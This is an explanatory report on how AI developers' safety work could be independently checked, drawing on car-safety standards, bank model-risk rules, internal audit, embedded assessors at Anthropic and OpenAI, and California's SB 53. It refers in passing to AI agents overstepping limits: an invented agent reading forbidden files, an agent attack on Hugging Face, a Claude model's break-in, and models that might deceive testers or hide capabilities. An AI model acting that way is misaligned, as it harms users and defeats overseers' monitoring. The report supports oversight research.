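ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its part on management, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard that engineers also use for industrial control systems. IEC 61508 distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. ISO 26262 has four grades of independence, which the engineering site 42how sets out. The last column applies them to the invented AI agent that read files outside its permitted folders.

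| Grade | Who carries out the review | Who could check the agent's failed test |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | A review is advisable; if it takes place, someone other than the author does it | A colleague, if anyone |
| I1 | A different person must do it | A colleague with the same manager |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct manager | A tester from the next team, even if both managers answer to the owner of the launch |
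| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, separate in management, resources and release authority | A tester whose pay, budget and release decisions do not depend on the owner of the launch |

I2 is weaker than it may sound because it covers only the immediate manager. Two teams can have different leaders who report to the same director, and that director may want the product released quickly. OpenAI's risk leaders would probably meet I2 when they judge a training run, since they report to the head of safety systems and not to the people training the model. They would not meet I3, because both groups belong to the research organisation.

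I3 includes independence in management, budget and release decisions, but the grades do not cover access to information, so a reviewer could meet I3 and still have to ask the project for its test logs.

### From a braking hazard to a reviewer

Engineers grade each dangerous event by estimating how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could keep control. These three estimates determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the highest, according to the conference organiser IQPC. A lower category covers hazards that need only ordinary quality control.

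Suppose a car maker develops brakes in which software, rather than a hydraulic line, carries the driver's command to the wheels. The brakes could fail completely at motorway speed. This could kill people, cars travel at that speed every day, and few drivers could avoid a crash without brakes. All three estimates are at the top of the scale, so the event is rated level D. The engineers then write a safety goal, for example that the car must always keep enough braking force to stop. The goal is also rated level D, as are the detailed requirements for sensors and software, unless the engineers divide a requirement between components under the standard's rules.

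The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, explains that the higher levels need a formal safety assessment by an assessor whose independence rises with the level. The brakes, at level D, need an assessor with I3 independence, who could work in a central safety department with its own director and budget, or for an outside firm, but not for the head of the brake project. A parking aid that sometimes brakes too sharply at walking pace would get a much lower level, and a colleague's check might be enough.

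This saves scarce specialists for the work that needs them most, but it gives the project team a reason to underrate the hazard. If the team convinces itself that most drivers could cope with failing brakes, the level drops and the reviewer can be less independent. Meta's product teams had a similar opportunity, because their own answers helped decide whether a project was low-risk. ISO 26262 requires engineers to test their assumptions about drivers' reactions later in development, which should catch some of the optimistic ones. Someone outside the project should also check the rating, whatever it is.

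Car makers enforce much of this through contracts. According to ZVEI, most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance with ISO 26262. The supplier has to produce evidence that it complies. A hospital or bank that buys an AI model could make similar demands without waiting for a new law.

The three estimates also apply to the invented agent. Any customer could trigger the fault with an ordinary request, so exposure is high. The customer can't see the agent opening the wrong files, so nobody can stop it. The severity depends on what is in the files. An executive who considered these points would worry more than one who saw only that 194 of 200 runs were clean.

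AI developers would find the estimates harder to make because they have no equivalent of decades of crash records. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, not the ordinary performance of a system that works as designed, and a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working as designed.

### What the reviewer has to know

ISO treats competence separately from independence, because an independent reviewer may still lack the skill to do the review. It requires a company to have a system for ensuring that people's competence matches their responsibilities. This applies to both safety managers and assessors, who need different skills. A safety manager plans, coordinates and tracks the safety work, and makes sure the reviews take place. An assessor of braking software has to know how such software fails and recognise when a test has missed one of those failures.

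The rule lets the company decide how much skill is enough and requires no licence. It would have helped with the manager who misread the six failed runs only if his company had first written down what his job required. An AI company could, for example, require anyone who approves test results to have already interpreted several sets under an experienced tester. It could then check this before appointing someone, which would be less awkward than questioning their skill two days before a launch.

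ISO also calls for safety staff to communicate well with other disciplines. This is a sensible addition to the independence grades, because separation can discourage communication. After Boeing separated its engineers from the people who certified their designs, the engineers became reluctant to talk to them.

### Effective challenge, and its replacement in 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) made effective challenge a guiding principle of their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from financial models that are wrong or misused. Effective challenge requires competence, the right incentives and influence, so it goes further than the car industry's grades. A reviewer who meets I3 does not provide effective challenge if their findings never change anything.

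Insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms also based their own rules on the guidance, according to a vendor's post, *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the guidance and issued a replacement, the law firm Orrick reports in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

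The new guidance is weaker than the old. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so the successor to the best-known statement of what a model reviewer needs does not cover the kind of model AI companies build. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, which had lobbied for the revision, welcomed the exclusion. He said the old guidance had created uncertainty and held back innovation.

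Some of the thinking behind effective challenge remains. The new guidance still warns about conflicting incentives between reporting lines, and Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* expects supervisors to keep asking whether the people who check models are independent and technically capable. An examiner can therefore raise these issues, but can't fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

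The replacement also resembles the car standard in matching the level of scrutiny to the stakes. According to Mondaq, a bank should consider how much money depends on a model and what the model is for, and examine the most important models most closely. It should also look at risks that several models share. Two models that each look safe may rely on the same economic forecast and fail together if the forecast is wrong. AI companies face a similar problem if nobody combines the findings of separate risk teams.

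In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners that places no new expectations on banks. The 2011 guidance never applied to AI developers, but they can still adopt effective challenge as a test of their own reviewers, as insurers did.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

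Banks also provide some evidence on whether the reporting line matters. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared US banks during the 2007 to 2008 crisis by whether the chief risk officer, the executive who oversees a bank's risks, reported to the board or to the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity, which in a crisis mostly meant smaller losses. Common measures of good governance, such as board independence, had little connection with performance or were associated with worse performance.

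The result is consistent with the case for separate reporting lines, but banks' reporting lines were not assigned at random. Cautious banks may be more likely both to have the risk officer report to the board and to avoid bad loans. Suppose 30 of 100 banks are cautious and lose 30% of their value in a crisis, while the other 70 lose 50%. If the risk officer reports to the board at 18 of the cautious banks and 7 of the others, those 25 banks lose 36% on average, and the remaining 75 lose 47%. The reporting line seems to reduce losses by 11 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example.

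Researchers can adjust for known differences between banks, but caution is hard to measure. Share returns also measure owners' gains and losses, and don't show whether a risk officer ever stopped a bad decision. The study is a good reason to take a direct line to the board seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how much safer such a line would make an AI company.

### An audit head with two bosses

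Internal audit, the third line of the three lines model, has two reporting lines. The head of internal audit reports functionally to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board approves her plan and budget, hears her findings, and has the main say over her appointment, pay and dismissal. She reports administratively to an executive, preferably the chief executive, who handles matters such as expenses, office space and the company's personnel rules.

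The arrangement is practical, since part-time directors can't approve every travel claim, but it leaves the executive some power over what gets audited. Suppose the audit head wants to hire someone who can read a model's training logs, and the executive says the company-wide hiring freeze applies to her too. She postpones the audit of dangerous-capability tests for a year. Without changing any of her findings, the executive has kept her from discovering any problems with those tests that year. A board can guard against this by asking her at each meeting, with no executives in the room, what she couldn't examine and why.

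### What internal auditors could do at an AI company

Schuett wants AI developers to have auditors of this kind because directors otherwise depend on what executives tell them. As a warning, he cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, after directors reportedly came to feel that he withheld information. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome.

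He suggests several tasks for the auditors. They could examine how a developer chooses its safety tests, and ask other companies what they test for, to find dangers that nobody has looked for. They could sit in when staff discuss test results and challenge interpretations that favor the launch. They could hire outsiders to attack the company's security. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Interviews matter most for this check, because a team that treats the promises as a formality will usually still have the right documents.

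Schuett's first caveat is that internal audit can slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that delay can also benefit the developer, and cites Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is not very convincing, because auditors who examine how a company handles catastrophic risk would not normally check the facts in a marketing demonstration.

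His second caveat is that senior management may capture the auditors, since executives can influence them informally even when the organisation chart keeps them apart. Schuett therefore wants outside assessors as well. His third caveat, perhaps the hardest to address now, is that internal audit depends on the auditors' skill. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and no established method exists for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

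Schuett also cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but, as with the banks, well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Detecting false invoices is also very different from judging whether a model is hiding what it can do.

### Scope, staffing, frequency and access

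*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a design paper from December 2025, addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
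| Staffing | Employees, a mixture of employees and outside specialists, or an outside firm | Outsiders may look more independent, but the company has to share more secrets |
| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, when something happens, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of safety and engineering staff |
| Access | Policies and charts, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical data such as logs and model weights | Less access protects secrets but limits what auditors can conclude |

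For the invented agent, an audit of the model would check whether 200 test runs resembled the way customers use it. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company's monitoring would detect the agent opening a forbidden file. An audit of decision-making would check whether earlier findings reached anyone above the first manager. The paper recommends combining these audits, because well-documented procedures can hide technical failures. Its example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented procedures for handling risks but left a known flaw unrepaired before its 2017 data breach.

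The paper favours a head of audit who is employed by the company and brings in outside specialists when she needs them. She can keep the most sensitive material to herself or her own staff. A young company's first choice need not be permanent: the British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI company that recruits auditors from its safety team must ensure they do not audit controls they recently designed. The paper suggests a cooling-off period, although this is hard to enforce if only three people in the company understand those controls.

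When to audit may be the most awkward choice. The paper puts major model releases at about 110 days apart, so a developer on that schedule would release roughly three models between yearly audits. A focused review after an incident takes six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases. The paper therefore keeps yearly audits mainly for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, and suggests checking the models more often. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would then have to audit the software.

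Auditors normally expect access to everything they need. At an AI developer, that could include model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. The paper proposes letting auditors work in secure rooms for limited periods, with their sessions monitored. If the company still refuses access to technical data, the auditors should state that their assurance is limited. This would at least stop a board from mistaking a review of policies for a test of the safeguards.

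These are arguments for certain designs, not results from an AI company that has tried these designs. Any audit takes staff time, but its benefits are less certain because they depend on what the auditors find and whether the board acts on it.

### How twelve developers scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, many of them about governance. Seven got 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft did best, with 50%, because its framework comes under the company's independent internal audit. But it was unclear whether Microsoft's auditors would judge the AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

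| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% or less |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched OpenAI's 90% for a board committee. The median company scored 20% across all the governance criteria, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on each one would have scored 75%. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, where copying the best practices would have earned only 39%. This suggests that developers know how to set up a committee or an audit team but have mostly chosen not to promise one, whereas nobody has good methods for measuring some of the dangers.

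The scores measure published promises, so a company that ignored a well-written policy would still score well. A company with strong auditors would score badly if its framework did not mention them. The criteria also give credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a committee that never asks a hard question could earn a high mark. SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the scores, had helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this, but a strict rule on independence would have required another assessor to score G42.

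Two companies weakened their commitments while the scoring was under way. xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give them uncensored versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework had named three councils that could review its safety decisions, but the company replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function", so employees could no longer learn from the framework which council to approach with a concern.

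SaferAI's scores for Anthropic are also out of date because they cover its May 2025 policy. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, so Anthropic might score higher on board oversight today. But in February 2026 it replaced the May 2025 policy with one that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. None of these changes created an internal auditor to tell the board how far to trust reports from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

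## METR, Apollo Research and others: outside assessors inside AI companies

Internal auditors of the kind Schuett wants are rare at AI companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead invited outside researchers into their offices to examine their safety work. These assessors can interpret technical evidence, and their managers are not responsible for meeting a release date. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and none is known to have the power to stop a release.

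### From testing a model to working inside the company

Outside testers usually work remotely, sending a model tasks over the internet and studying its answers. The developer sometimes gives them access less than a week before the model's release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things.

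A tester of this kind could have run the invented agent 200 times and counted how often it opened forbidden files, but she could not have learned whether the company's monitoring would detect this, whether employees were using a less restricted version, or whether a manager had already recorded the fault as a known issue.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this is the only practical way to examine many of the risks that arise inside a company. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal test, before outsiders had meaningfully examined how OpenAI contained its agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that a developer can show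 assessors more on its own premises than it could safely send out, and that assessors who already know the systems can investigate an incident faster.

AI companies have given outside assessors more access in stages. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

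### What an assessor needs from the agreement

Charnock and colleagues want assessors and developers to agree on terms before the work starts. The developer should give assessors any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. If the agreement only lists certain documents, the assessor has to argue for everything else, instead of the developer having to justify a refusal.

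The paper recommends that assessors stay at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A short visit might cover only one model, and a company can take extra care for a few weeks while it knows outsiders are watching. Assessors would keep editorial control of their reports. The developer could remove sensitive information within narrow limits, and the assessors would tell readers whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

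Having assessors in the building also has drawbacks. They may come across trade secrets they were not looking for, their findings can create legal trouble, and staff who answer their questions have less time for other work. The paper suggests vetting assessors, limiting what they can take away, and writing cooling-off periods into contracts. The concern about secrets is reasonable, since METR works with several competing companies. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

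### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an assessor's report also need to know how much it can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. For the invented agent, the levels might work as follows.

- **Level 1** was the best existing practice when the paper appeared. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. A reader could trust that the agent failed 6 of 200 runs, but would have to take the company's word that customers get the same version.
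- At **level 2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. A reader could also have some trust in the auditor's account of what managers did with the result.
- **Level 3** requires still fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of the company's systems and decisions. A reader could trust a conclusion about the company as a whole, unless the company had deceived the auditor skilfully.
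- An auditor at **level 4** can rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusions, so a reader no longer has to assume that the company was honest.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now. The levels measure confidence in the audit, so a level 2 audit could find with some confidence that a company is unsafe. They also recommend that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. A clean report on the agent would therefore expire if the company retrained the model.

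The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would get more work if companies adopted the paper's advice. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Their interest in auditing does not make the scale less useful, but companies and regulators may want someone else to decide which level an audit has reached.

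### What the assessors may examine

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work.

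OpenAI had already given METR and Redwood Research access twice. They investigated the attack on Hugging Face in the summer, and METR reported on 22 October that one employee from each had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Length and team | Systems and internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing; six people | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
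| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site; three people | Could not question the model involved or directly access infrastructure data |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, reported in October 2026 | Monitoring of internal models | Three weeks; two people | The monitoring system |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; six people | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; no internal messages |
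| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A first phase, with a second assessment under discussion | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; no internal messages |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; no internal messages |
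| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | The inner workings of models; no internal messages |

METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its two current assessments make the best comparison. At Anthropic it can trace a problem from a model's behaviour to the decisions of the people in charge, while at OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. In a footnote that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A small team can examine a single run thoroughly, and OpenAI did not choose a trivial one, but the assessment would not cover a problem in any other run.

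Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, nobody seems to be assigned to check whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed every release it should have. Transluce may get closer to this in 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks, with information on how test results affect release decisions.

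### What they may say, and to whom

Assessors may see something important and still be unable to tell anyone. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

| Assessor and company | Talking to staff | Limits on publication | Payment | Whom the assessor may inform |
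|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Cuts in a few defined categories; no veto | None | The public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before others can have a substantive conversation | Cuts of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Unclear | The public, in two reports |
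| METR at OpenAI | Discussions that OpenAI considers necessary for the assessment | Cuts of confidential information | None | The public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved researchers | Cuts of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI executives, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Cuts of confidential information | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

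Anthropic can make METR remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing what was cut, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) ("Anthropic gives an NGO employee access"). OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "non-public information" is much broader, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, but Transluce can tell readers if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms rule out cuts made only because a finding is unfavourable.

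Apollo's rule about conversations with staff may be more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may be mistaken and a public report would spread the mistake. But if the logs are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

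Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because unreleased models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face and in the incident of 20 September. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report, would learn of it, but the public would not.

Payment threatens METR's independence less than it does a commercial auditor's. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it had the money to continue if it lost a company's goodwill.

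Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it seems closer to a contractor's help than to independent review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

Anthropic also works with assessors who have much less freedom than METR, which is the only one at the highest of the company's three levels, according to Infobae. Assessors at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

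### The dispute over Altman's promise

On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded assessors, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its programme in November, many safety researchers said it fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio).

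Internal messages can contain doubts that never reach a formal report. During Columbia's last flight, an assessor who read only the minutes of the mission managers' meeting would not have learned of the foam strike, which engineers had been discussing by email for days.

Letting an assessor speak only to approved employees also limits what the assessor can learn. Von Arx said that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing. A company that chooses those employees can leave out people who might say something awkward, or may not know who has noticed a problem. An employee who is afraid of her manager also can't go to Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved her. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who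 work on alignment risks.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. The magazine has an interest in the matter because its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the restrictions largely matches what the assessors have published.

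OpenAI replied that no standard exists for embedded assessments, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

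OpenAI is right that the practice is new. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, from May 2026, offers advice that the company hopes will inform standards. The AI Evaluator Forum does have a set of minimum conditions, which Transluce will use to describe how it worked. But the promise has a meaning even without a technical standard. Employees can normally message a colleague without the company's approval. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

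The terms announced in November did not fulfill Altman's promise, but it is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, who was also dismissed, says outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. Both men have a dispute with OpenAI, but they knew more about these negotiations than most critics did.

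Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short, but he welcomes it as valuable work by credible organisations that OpenAI was not forced to let in. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. If OpenAI still approves every conversation then, it will be hard to blame that on the lack of a standard, especially since Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and agreed to more open terms in October.

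### How far outsiders make up for a manager's lack of skill

An assessor from Apollo or METR would probably see how serious the failed test was. But if her contact at the company is the manager in the invented case, he may misread her report just as he misread the engineer's. She has an advantage over the engineer because the manager does not control her pay and she may be able to go above him. Still, the company will benefit from her skill only if the person who receives her report can understand the finding, or at least knows when to ask for help.

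According to Infobae, Anthropic sets four conditions for outside assessors: expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The first two correspond to competence and incentives, two of the three things bank regulators require for effective challenge. The third, influence, is missing except for the pressure that publication can create. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners represent an authority that can give a bank orders, while METR can only publish its views.

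Even skilled assessors cannot read everything. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Some arithmetic supports him. If METR's six employees each read 200 transcripts each working day, they would need nearly six months to read the 141,000 in Anthropic's first search for incidents and about 1,600 years to read the 481 million in the later search.

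Assessors therefore have to use AI to sort the material, which introduces errors. The team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the team's three members, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together. A company might reasonably conclude that outsiders are no better at this work than its own staff. Outsiders would then contribute mainly by having less reason to accept a reassuring answer.

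Even a skilled assessor depends on the company's records. METR's reviews of Anthropic in early 2026 could not consider a Claude model's break-in that January, because Anthropic did not discover it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Outsiders can therefore help even before they read anything, by asking for records that nobody inside had thought to examine.

Skilled assessors are also scarce. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both companies' safety work. OpenAI has some protection against this because it uses four organisations with different methods, but their scopes are separate, so they will rarely check the same thing.

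Assessors may also soften their criticism to keep their access, even if they take no fee. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI has not settled the terms. Transluce's researchers may believe that a harsh report would lose them the chance to find something more serious later. Meta's privacy assessor has better protection, because Meta cannot remove it without the agreement of an independent board committee. Apollo Research argued on 1 October for "persistent, deep access", which would be more useful if the company could not withdraw it after a critical report.

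### What happens to a finding

METR sent Anthropic a 26-page report after its three-week exercise in March. METR (2026) found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring system, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had since fixed some of them. This shows that the findings reached people who could act on them, but not whether the other weaknesses were harmless, difficult to repair or a low priority.

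Reviews can also be published late. METR posted its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Anthropic had released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, so customers and lawmakers who relied on the published reviews could not read them before the model went on sale. METR had tested Opus 5.5 separately and may have given Anthropic its comments on the report earlier.

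Suppose an assessor working on Transluce's terms sees the failed test result two days before the launch. She can take it to her contact, then to OpenAI's executives or the Safety and Security Committee. But Transluce says this route is for disagreements about access, cuts and other conditions, so it is less clear who must respond to an urgent danger. She also can't publish the result while the model is still internal. On METR's terms at Anthropic, she could publish without approval, but she would first have to write the report and let the company check it for protected information. At either company, phoning someone who can halt the launch would be faster, and the agreement could name that person in advance.

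Charnock and colleagues describe four escalation arrangements: no formal route, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government body. They recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish a list of the recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan, and report its progress. The assessors' quarterly reports would list recommendations the company had not yet addressed. This would make it harder for a manager to ignore a finding, because he would have to explain each quarter why it was still open.

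As embedded assessment matures, the paper proposes that assessors take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own arrangements fail. Until that is possible, a company could give them limited authority to stop a release. For example, a written objection might hold a release for up to 48 hours, or until a board committee replied. A false alarm would then delay the release by no more than two days. The directors would need to be available at short notice. They would also need their own technical adviser, because the executives explaining the evidence to them would be the ones who want the launch. Assessors might have reasons to refuse this power, since an assessor who let a release go ahead that then caused harm would later have to investigate a decision she had taken part in.

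## California, Illinois, the European Union and the White House: rules on escalation and audit

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let outside assessors in and set most of the terms themselves. California and Illinois have passed laws that take some of these choices away from the largest developers. The European Union has a code on who in a company should be responsible for each part of its safety work, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these measures gives safety staff or outside assessors the power to stop a release.

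### California: an anonymous channel to the board

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

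A large developer must give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

She can also report a breach of the law's rules on safety frameworks and reporting. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee can report the company for breaking any promise in it. But the company decides what most of those promises are. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's "internal governance practices", without specifying whom safety staff should report to. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it would seem to comply even if it disclosed that they weren't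 involved. Because employees can report broken promises, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

The channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a problem has no right to use it, although an older California whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation.

### One report, from January to June

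Suppose an engineer on a large developer's safety team finds that colleagues have switched off monitoring for AI agents on one group of computers to speed up a training run. The company's published framework promises to monitor all its agents, so she has grounds to report a breach. She reports it through the channel on Monday 11 January 2027.

| Date | What SB 53 guarantees | What the company decides |
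|---|---|---|
| 11 January | She can report without giving her name | Who reads the report, and whether that person works for the head of research |
| 11 February | She gets an update on the investigation and any action taken | Who investigates, and how quickly |
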